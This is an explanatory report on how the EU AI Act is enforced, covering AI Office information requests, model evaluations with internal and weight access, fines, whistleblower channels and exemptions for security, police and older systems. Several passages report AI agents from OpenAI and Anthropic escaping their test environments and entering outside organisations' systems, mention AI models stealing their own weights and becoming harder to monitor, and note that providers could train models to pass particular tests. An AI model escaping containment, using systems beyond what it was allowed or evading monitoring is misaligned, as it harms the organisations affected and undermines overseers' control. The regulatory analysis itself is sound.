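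In the earlier example, the larger model's training passed 10^25 operations, so the Office would already have the provider's model report. It could ask for the raw test results behind the report, or for the minutes of the meeting at which managers accepted the remaining risk.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to documents isn't enough. Providers decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling providers how to make them. The gap is narrower for companies that signed the Code of Practice, because they must explain to the Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. But each provider explains this in its own terms, so the explanations are hard to compare.

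Model providers must answer the AI Office's requests for information, even though the Office called its first ones "Simple request for information". Companies can ignore simple requests about AI systems, but Article 91 doesn't distinguish between simple and binding requests to model providers. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request among the grounds for a fine.

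Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also says that companies are legally obliged to reply, but adds that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a fine can follow if the company ignores that one too. Article 91, as adopted in 2024, doesn't require a second request, so this is probably how the Commission intends to proceed rather than a right that providers have.

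### Testing the model

The Office can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92, after consulting the European AI Board. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission must specify in a decision what access it wants and by when. It can demand:

- access through the interface that customers' software uses;
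- internal access, up to everything the provider's own employees can use;
- the source code and the *weights*, another name for the trained parameters;
- the infrastructure on which the model runs;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the evaluators interact with it.

Internal access matters because the public version of a model may refuse dangerous requests that the same model could carry out without its safeguards. An evaluator who sees only the public version learns how well the refusals work, but not what would happen if someone bypassed them. The regulation doesn't mention internal versions, but access equal to that of employees should normally include them.

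The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the access, so a provider can't comply by offering access too slow for serious testing. Overall, the Commission gets much more access than a national authority gets to a hiring tool.

The European Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' access, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. If a provider could read the evaluators' questions, it could work out which dangers worried the Office and train the next version to pass those particular tests. But switching off the logs also makes it harder for the provider to notice somebody stealing the model's weights.

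The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Act's scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, which is sensible because few organisations can test the most advanced models and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts about independence arise later.

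### Ordering changes or stopping a release

Under Article 93, the AI Office can tell a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. The Office can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Article calls these orders "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

As adopted in 2024, the article oddly lets the Office demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but not with Article 55, on systemic risk. If the provider of the larger model protected its weights badly, the Office would apparently have to evaluate the model before it could order better protection. The Office could instead restrict the model, but that would be fairly drastic for a security fault that the provider could fix in a week.

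As with AI systems, a provider can avoid an order by offering commitments that the Commission accepts and makes binding. For models, this happens during a structured dialogue.

In urgent cases, the European Commission can order *interim measures*, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal proceeding. It must have initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the closest the Act comes to a veto over a model's release, but unlike with medicines, the Commission has to justify keeping the product off the market.

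The Office would also have to learn of the danger in time. A provider can wait until the day of release to send its model report, so the Office would probably have to find out earlier from the provider's safety framework, a request for information or an employee. A provider might also challenge the power to block a release. The Commission based the regulation on two paragraphs of the Act that let it set detailed procedures, and a court could decide that blocking a release goes beyond procedure.

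Withdrawal applies only to the EU market, so it wouldn't stop a company from running or testing the same model in California. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools but points out that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or moved to another model (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Pandit wants regulators to clarify which preventive measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider fixes its safety problems.

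### Fines and the provider's defence

According to the law firm WSGR, the maximum fine for large model providers is the same as for breaches of the high-risk rules, so a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion again risks a fine of about €1.1 billion. The maximum for any provider with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €60 million could in theory lose a quarter of it.

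Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask for more time. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, but may not share confidential parts with the company. The Court of Justice can review the fine, as it can for AI systems.

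The European Commission has five years to fine a provider after a breach, counted from the end of the breach if it is ongoing. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. A provider is therefore unlikely to avoid a fine because an investigation is slow, though the model may be long out of use by the time the Commission decides.

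### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

The Act's scientific panel can send the Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but isn't on the list. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission may then use any of its powers, but doesn't have to. If the panel needs information from a provider for its work, it can ask the Commission to request it.

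The panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the start of August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The panel doesn't appear to have published an alert yet.

The Office opened three reporting channels at about the same time:

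- The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with providers of models or AI systems.
- A separate channel is for *downstream providers*, companies that build AI systems on someone else's model and think the model's provider has broken the rules.
- The Complaint Tool is for anyone, but covers only the AI systems under the Office's supervision.

The software firm could therefore complain if its model supplier refused to explain the model's limits. If the Commission opened a proceeding because of that complaint, it would have to hear the firm before closing the case without a decision. A newspaper that thinks a company trained a model on its articles can also write to the Office, but the Act doesn't give it the firm's formal right to complain, and there is no dedicated tool for such complaints.

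The whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable of the three for safety, because employees know about failed tests and ignored warnings that the Office would otherwise have to suspect before it could ask about them.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before the requests as very cooperative.

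Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how providers stop people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model. They also covered how much access providers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen wouldn't name the recipients, but said some developers of the most advanced models were among them. Others didn't get a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

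The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Only 21 companies had signed the whole Code by September, so the Office was also questioning companies that had not signed all of it.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped their testing environments and entered the systems of outside organisations (Hugging Face in OpenAI's case, three others in Anthropic's). Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a 14 October Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

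Uuk relays a report that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions are more specific than the August ones, which suggests that the Office was reading the answers.

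On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal proceeding, an Article 92 evaluation or a fine involving any model provider. It doesn't have to announce evaluations, so one could be under way at another company.

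Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and investigations normally start with requests for information. Uuk, who follows the Act for the Future of Life Institute, called the requests only "a necessary first step" in a comment that Soares quotes. The organisations and researchers who wrote to EU leaders in November also urged that the Office go on to use its stronger powers, which range from evaluating models to removing them from the market and fining providers.

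### Who told the Commission about the incidents

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face incident. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the EU had learned of it from a corporate blog. But *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

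The official's account is more convincing, because the Commission was in a position to know who had contacted it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also states that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Benifei may have been describing how the public and members of Parliament found out.

But the Commission doesn't always hear about incidents from the company. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' more serious claims.

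Euractiv also reports that OpenAI sent no formal report about a German-language website that OpenAI's agents had used as a discussion forum. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a consultant's blog post, claims that OpenAI did file one. Euractiv is probably right, since its reporter was in contact with the Commission and wrote ten days after the post.

It is harder to settle whether OpenAI had to report these incidents, because a break-in that causes none of the harms in the Act's definition may not count as a serious incident. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar incidents in future may not qualify.

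Hennis points out that the Code of Practice also refers to *near misses*, which the Act never mentions. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, a signatory must reassess its safety framework. But the Code only requires signatories to report serious incidents, so a provider could know about near misses without the Office knowing.

The Act also leaves the investigation of an incident to the company. GovAI criticises the EU's rules for not requiring an independent outside investigation. The Office could carry one out under Article 92, but it would have to decide to do so in each case.

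### Models that are still in testing

Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during internal tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such tests. On the narrow reading, a provider has no duties under the Act until it places the model on the market. On the broad reading, which the Commission supports, the duties on systemic risk start with training. The Act's text supports both readings to some extent.

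| Provision | What it covers | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions | Mostly the narrow one |
| Article 3(63) | Leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose model | The narrow one |
| Article 52 | Requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold, or of learning that they will | The broad one |
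| Article 55(1)(b) | Requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use | The broad one |
| Recital 114 | Calls for testing before release and for suitable measures throughout a model's lifecycle | The broad one |

Supporters of the narrow reading see the Act as a product law. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models in testing. A toy company, for example, doesn't break toy safety law when a prototype catches fire in its workshop, though other laws apply if the fire spreads next door.

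The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The strongest support for this is the word "development" in Article 55. If the duties began only at release, a provider would have to manage the risks of development after development had ended. The comparison with a toy is also weaker for a model that can reach thousands of other companies' computers before its release.

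The exception for real-world testing gives the Commission limited help when an agent escapes from a closed test. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. The escaped agent has reached the real world, but its provider didn't plan a trial there.

Whether the Act applies depends largely on which model was involved. Article 2(8) excludes testing only before a model is on the market, so a provider can't easily rely on it for new tests of a model it already sells in the EU. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that the OpenAI incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The case for applying the Act is weaker for the unreleased model, but it would be stronger if both models came from the same initial training run, because the Commission treats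 such models as one.

The Commission may also be able to use the Act without settling the dispute. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A provider must assess a model's risks before releasing it. If a test had shown that the model could escape, and the provider released it without properly reassessing the risks, the Commission could base its case on the release. It couldn't use this approach for a model that the provider never releases.

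OpenAI and Anthropic might also argue that the Commission can't punish them for what they did before August. The duties on systemic risk already applied at the time of the incidents, but the Commission couldn't yet fine model providers. It would have a stronger case if the same weakness in testing had continued after its powers began.

The broad reading seems better for models already on the market and for tests done before a release. For a model that the company never releases, the narrow reading is at least as plausible. Only the Court of Justice can settle this, and only after somebody brings a case.

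### Models used only inside a company

A company may also finish a model and keep it for its own staff. The model is no longer in testing, but the company hasn't sold it to anyone.

Under Recital 97, a company's duties for a model it uses internally depend on whether that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to summarise its own meetings would probably have no duties under the Act. If the same model checked every request to the company's public chatbot, it would be essential to a service, and the duties should apply if the company offers the chatbot in the EU.

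Research is harder to classify. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write training data and code for the next model it will sell. The company could call this an internal process or part of its research. The Commission could reply that the new product wouldn't exist without the unreleased model. The recital doesn't specify how direct the connection between the internal use and the product has to be. Recitals also don't create duties by themselves, though they help courts interpret a law.

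The Office also has few ways to discover such a model. A company that takes the narrow reading might decide that an internal model isn't a general-purpose model under Article 3(63), and so not notify the Commission even if the training passed the compute threshold. The Office's best way to learn of the model may then be the whistleblower channel. Martino Lena mentions Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading companies. This would make internal models much harder to overlook.

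### Staff and political pressure

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. In the same week, a Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The figures of 36 and 38 are probably different counts of the same unit.

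The Office's staff must read model reports and incident reports, assess the answers to the August requests and prepare any formal proceedings. The Office also has to supervise many AI systems under the 2026 amendments. A company under investigation can assign more lawyers and engineers to one case than the Office has for all its cases.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This makes sense for systemic risk, because a small number of companies account for most of it. Outside experts can also do some of the testing, but Office staff still have to decide what to test and judge whether the results are good enough, and that work would be hard to contract out.

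The Office also faces political pressure from Washington. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Most of the leading model providers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could bring a similar reaction. In July, Touzet and others signed an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers early despite such pressure. Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

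The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, an increase of about a quarter. The new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so if proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic open in December or January, the Office will probably begin them with roughly the staff it had in July.

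## Uses and systems exempt from the Act or from public view

The Act does not apply to systems that an army or intelligence service uses only for defence or national security. It does cover police and border systems, but keeps much of the information about them from the public. Many high-risk systems that companies first sell before the rules take effect are also exempt. The Act also excludes research and testing before release, and providers can claim an exemption for systems that perform minor tasks.

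### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. The exemption extends to the Act's bans, so an intelligence service could build a face database by scraping the internet without breaking the Act, although national law or human rights law might forbid it.

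Governments base the exclusion of military and national security uses mainly on the EU treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Lawmakers also considered international law a more suitable framework for the armed forces. Another argument is practical: intelligence services would be reluctant to show their methods to product-safety inspectors.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The Act doesn't cover a program that an intelligence service buys to search video for faces, but it does cover police use of the same program to look for burglars. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the police use the program on protesters whom the government calls a security threat, because the Act doesn't define national security.

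An open letter published by Amnesty International (2023) warned that the lack of an agreed definition invites abuse, citing Pegasus, spyware that some member states had used against journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, told Computer Weekly that the exemption gives countries and companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card". While the Act was under negotiation, EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* predicted that governments could "recycle" banned systems for national security. The Good Lobby's *State lobbyists roll back AI Act*, which draws on reporting by the journalists' group Investigate Europe, says France led the member states that pushed for the security exceptions.

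Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion may conflict with a 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice, *La Quadrature du Net*. The Court distinguished what a state does itself from what it makes private companies do, and held that EU law applied when governments required telecoms companies to keep customers' data for national security. By that reasoning, the Act shouldn't exempt private contractors so broadly. But the Court was interpreting an older privacy law, and EU lawmakers don't have to regulate everything the treaties allow them to. The judgment is more useful against a government that defines national security too broadly, because the Court also held that merely invoking national security doesn't make EU law inapplicable.

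### Live face recognition by the police

Suppose the police want to use one of the exceptions to the ban on live face recognition in public places to find a man suspected of armed robbery. Under Article 5, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, they would have to go through these steps:

1. Check that national law allows the search. Armed robbery is one of 16 entries on the Act's list of serious crimes, but it must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.
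2. Complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in the EU database. In an emergency, they can register it afterwards.
3. Convince a court or an independent authority that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that they have limited its duration, its area and the people they are looking for.
4. Notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use.
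5. Find other grounds before taking any decision with adverse legal effects for him, because a match alone isn't enough.

The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, though the cameras have to scan everyone who walks past. Each year the national authorities report to the Commission how many requests the courts received and how they decided them. The Commission publishes combined figures without operational details.

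This is much stricter than anything that applies to the ranking tool, but it covers only live identification. The Act counts identification after "limited short delays" as live, so that the police can't avoid the ban by waiting a moment, but it doesn't specify how long those delays can be. Searching recorded footage is a high-risk use, and the rules for high-risk uses start only in December 2027.

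### What happened in Hungary and Italy

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament changed the law to let police use face recognition to identify and fine people at banned Pride events. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* calls this live identification and says it could also be used on people who commit offences as minor as jaywalking. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, said the Act no longer allowed such use, according to heise online's *Pride parades*.

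A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying the answer depended on whether the police used live or retrospective software, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. If the software was live, the Hungarian law was almost certainly illegal, because attending a banned march isn't on the Act's list of serious crimes. If the police filmed the march and searched the footage that evening, the Act's ban on live facial recognition might not apply, though data protection law and the right to peaceful assembly still would.

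Nearly 50 rights groups asked the Commission to act in June 2025. On 30 September, before a Pride event in Pécs, three groups called for legal proceedings against Hungary. The Commission had apparently not opened a case under the Act by then (ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025)).

Italy's government changed its rules on face recognition before they took effect. The lower house of parliament halted a vote on them on 30 July 2026 after criticism from the opposition, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). A Commission spokesperson publicly reminded Italy of the ban, and on 4 August the cabinet approved a revised decree. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) says that the basic plan stayed the same, but both a prosecutor and a judge must now review each use. The revised decree also rules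 out a permanent biometric archive and gives the privacy authority a stronger role. Italy had switched the technology on by 1 October, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026).

The Commission's warning probably helped in Italy, but the governing parties also disagreed about the decree. The Act only requires a member state to send such national rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. The Commission can't approve or reject them in advance. It can sue the country afterward, but the case may take years.

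Member states can also be stricter than the Act. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan asked its government to be stricter and to make oversight more transparent.

### Police and border systems outside public view

Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Computer Weekly that the most dangerous systems "are not meaningfully banned" when police and migration authorities use them. The Act's text supports part of this criticism. The ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and education, so a border force may use an AI lie detector on asylum seekers if other laws permit it. The ban on predicting crime from a profile doesn't stop a border force from scoring travellers for the risk of irregular migration. Both uses are high-risk, so they will have to meet the Act's requirements for such systems, but the public will learn little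 about them.

Providers and public deployers must register most police, migration and border systems in a closed section of the EU database. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems can see that section. Its entries are shorter than public ones and leave out how a system works, what data it uses and any summary of a fundamental rights assessment.

The argument for secrecy is that criminals and smugglers could use the details to avoid detection. That is a good reason to hide what triggers an alert at the border, but a weaker reason to hide that a border force scores travellers at all. It also doesn't explain why the entries leave out information that only officials would see. The supervising authority should receive the rights assessment separately under Article 27, but the Commission and authorities in other countries may not receive it.

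Police forces that develop their own high-risk systems keep the technical documentation on their premises. They must let the supervising authority see it or get a copy immediately on request, but only authority staff with the right security clearance may read it. An authority with few cleared staff would therefore struggle to use this power.

The transparency duties have similar exceptions. The police needn't tell people that a system is reading their emotions, or that they are chatting with a machine, where the law authorises the system for detecting or investigating crime. A chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still be identified as a machine.

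### Emergency use before assessment

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete. The authority may do this only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health or key infrastructure. For example, if a flood overwhelmed a region's emergency lines, the authority could permit a system that ranks emergency calls for a limited period while its provider completes the assessment.

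Before granting permission, the authority must conclude that the system meets the high-risk requirements. It then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If any of them objects, or if the Commission considers the permission unlawful, the Commission decides whether the permission remains valid. This exception involves more state control than the self-assessment such a system normally needs.

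In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before requesting permission. They must make the request during or after the use "without undue delay", whereas for live face recognition they have at most 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results. This protects people less than it seems to, because discarding the results doesn't undo decisions already based on them, such as sending an ambulance to the wrong house.

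### Systems first sold before the rules start

Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. The European Union explained in 2026 that the date of the first sale counts for every later copy, so a provider that lawfully sold one copy before the rules began can go on selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements.

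Suppose the software firm first sells its ranking tool in November 2027, a month before the rules for hiring tools begin. The results in 2029 would be:

| What happens in 2029 | Do the high-risk rules apply? |
|---|---|
| The retailer keeps using the 2027 version | No |
| The firm sells the same version to a second retailer | No |
| The firm fixes a crash and changes the colours | Almost certainly not |
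| The firm replaces the model that scores applicants | Probably |
| The firm sells the 2027 version in an edition meant for city councils | Yes, by 2 August 2030 |
| The firm launches a completely new tool | Yes, immediately |

The retailer is exempt along with the firm. The Act wouldn't require the retailer to assign anyone to oversee the tool or to tell applicants about it, though equality and data protection law would still apply. A rejected applicant could therefore have fewer rights than someone rejected by a nearly identical tool that went on sale two months later.

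The Act doesn't define a significant change in design. A 2024 recital treats it as equivalent to a substantial modification, but the definition of that term refers to the provider's original conformity assessment, which the 2027 tool never had. Replacing the scoring model would probably count, but a small adjustment might not.

The exemption could also discourage improvements. If the firm discovers in 2029 that the tool ranks women too low, retraining it might bring it under the full rules, while leaving it alone would not. But the risk of discrimination claims gives the firm a reason to fix the tool, and customers may prefer one with a CE mark. Most software also changes too often to stay exempt for long.

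Lawmakers wanted to give providers enough time to comply and spare them from certifying existing products again. But when they postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses by sixteen months, they also moved the cut-off date for exempting older systems, so any system first sold in those months can qualify for the exemption. Exempt systems don't have to be in the EU database, so an official who finds no entry for a hiring tool can't tell whether it is exempt or its provider has broken the law.

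Older systems intended for public authorities are exempt only temporarily, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. The deadline is 31 December 2030 for AI in the EU's large databases on visas, asylum and border crossings, if it was in use before August 2027. This is probably the exemption "until 2031" that the campaign group Statewatch criticised in a report summarised by Digital Watch's *EU criticised for secretive security AI plans*. The Act's bans apply to all these systems regardless of age.

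### Who checks the state

Article 74(8) requires a data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise police, migration, border and justice systems. Otherwise, a government that uses AI on its own citizens could be tempted to appoint a lenient supervisor. Under EU law, the independent body must have its own staff and budget. Its head can't take instructions from anyone, and the government can't dismiss the head for an unwelcome decision. An interior ministry therefore can't supervise its own police force's AI. The supervisor also may not interfere with judges' work in court.

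The safeguards are weaker for other public bodies. If a city council uses the ranking tool or a system that decides who gets benefits, an ordinary market surveillance authority checks it. That authority must act independently and impartially, but the Act doesn't give its head the same protection against dismissal.

Governments can defend their freedom to spare public bodies from fines by arguing that a fine only moves money between public budgets and may leave a hospital or school with less to spend. EU data protection law gives them a similar choice. Germany generally exempts public bodies from those fines, while Ireland caps them at €1 million. An authority can still order a public body to correct or stop using a system, which may matter more to a police force than a fine would.

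The European Data Protection Supervisor checks AI at the EU's own institutions and agencies, such as the police agency Europol, except the Court of Justice when it is acting as a court. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has no authority over these systems, so the Commission doesn't supervise itself. The Supervisor can fine an EU body up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and up to €750,000 for breaking other rules. The fines go into the EU's general budget, which also funds most of these bodies.

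## Whether this amounts to government supervision: the competing answers

Scholars, officials and companies have reached five conclusions about whether the Act amounts to government supervision. They disagree partly about facts, such as how well authorities can check what companies declare, and partly about what counts as supervision.

### Product certification, done mostly by companies

Many legal scholars see the Act as a scheme in which companies certify their own products with little direct involvement by the state. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued this about the first draft, which contained pages of rules for notified bodies but required providers to use one in almost no situations. The Commission estimated that enforcement would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff at member state level, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered dangerously optimistic.

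Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, similarly criticise the final law for treating AI systems like lifts or toys when many of them are part of how an organisation makes decisions about people. Relying on product recalls means accepting that some harm will happen first, whereas the question under EU fundamental rights law is normally whether somebody violated a right, not how much harm they did. They also point out that systems affecting safety tend to be assessed by an outside body, while those affecting rights are mostly assessed by their own providers.

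In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) warn that combining product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the differences between the two traditions. In an earlier version, they said the Act might deliver too little of both.

Some evidence suggests that self-certification lets more bad products through. Derek Larson and Sara Jordan compared toy recalls over two years in the United States, where an independent laboratory must test children's toys, and in the EU, where most makers certify their own. Recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. But more recalls can also mean that authorities are looking harder, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from self-certification.

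One objection is that "certification" leaves out what authorities can do after the sale. Another is that lawmakers strengthened the Act after 2021, when they added complaints, explanations for affected people, fundamental rights assessments and duties for general-purpose models. A third is that self-assessment must follow a fixed legal procedure. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) assessed a facial emotion recognition system with a detailed catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, and concluded that this would not count as the conformity assessment the Act requires.

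The certification view describes the ranking tool well until it goes on sale. It hardly describes general-purpose models, which have no conformity assessment or CE mark. One part of the criticism still applies after the later changes. As Kaminski and Selbst note, people can sue a data protection authority that mishandles their complaint, and can also sue the company. The AI Act creates neither right, so whether a rejected applicant can sue a market surveillance authority depends on national law.

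### Co-regulation under the threat of enforcement

In *co-regulation*, the state sets the goals and threatens to enforce them, while private bodies and companies work out the details. Two of the Act's negotiators, Benifei and Artigas (2025), described the Code of Practice in roughly these terms. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* urged the Commission to ensure a strong Code and reject any version that didn't reflect the Act's core principles. The Commission and the European AI Board judged the final Code adequate in August 2025.

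The case for this arrangement is that engineers know more about their systems than lawmakers do, and the techniques change faster than a parliament can amend a law. Companies have a reason to take the details seriously because an authority may later disagree with them. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", a hard legal shell around softer standards. They mean this partly as a warning, because a law that leaves most of its substance to others could turn out quite permissive.

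The arrangement is also looser than Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which a public agency approves each company's rules. Nobody approves the software firm's threshold for an acceptable gap between women and men, and the AI Office receives a model provider's safety framework but does not have to approve it.

Co-regulation also depends on companies believing the threat. Suppose proper bias testing costs the software firm €200,000 a year, and an authority would fine it €2 million for skipping the tests. If the firm cares only about the fine, testing saves it money only when the yearly chance of getting caught is above 10%. A firm that has never heard of an inspection will probably put the chance well below that, though customers, lawsuits and conscience matter too.

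### Real public supervision

The Commission presents the Act as a law that public authorities enforce. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*, Pisonero Hernández reports that before the AI Office's powers began, Virkkunen stressed that answering its requests and, where necessary, giving it access to models would become mandatory. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance, but add that complex questions remain about whether authorities can enforce the Act.

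On this view, self-assessment is only the first step, much like a tax return. Taxpayers work out what they owe, but few people would deny that the state supervises taxes, since officials can examine records, visit premises and demand more money. Market surveillance authorities and the AI Office have comparable powers, up to taking a product off the market.

A tax office can check many returns against reports from employers and banks, but an authority has few independent records to compare with the software firm's bias test. It therefore has to run its own test or trust the firm's.

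A second objection is that legal powers don't amount to supervision until there are authorities to use them. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the companies that assess products complained that authorities were missing. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents them, said the system couldn't fully function without national structures (Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). Many countries still had gaps in these structures in mid-2026. For now, the evidence of real supervision is much stronger for the largest model providers, who have already had to answer the AI Office's questions, than for sellers of hiring tools.

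### Too much state control

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known version of this criticism in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the Commission. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks. The leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. In October 2026, 59 leaders from business, technology and science made "Simplification over Suffocation" the first priority in The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026).

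These critics can accept that officials don't approve every product, because vague duties and large fines can still give officials a lot of control. A company has to guess what officials will accept and may drop a useful product to be safe. Compliance is also a heavier burden for small companies. A cost of €200,000 is 1% of annual turnover for a firm with a turnover of €20 million, but about 0.03% for the software firm, which has a turnover of €600 million.

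The American government objects too. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and Uuk reports that Washington also opposes international rules, arguing that they would hurt innovation. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, told Euronews that the compute threshold for systemic risk is outdated and should be higher.

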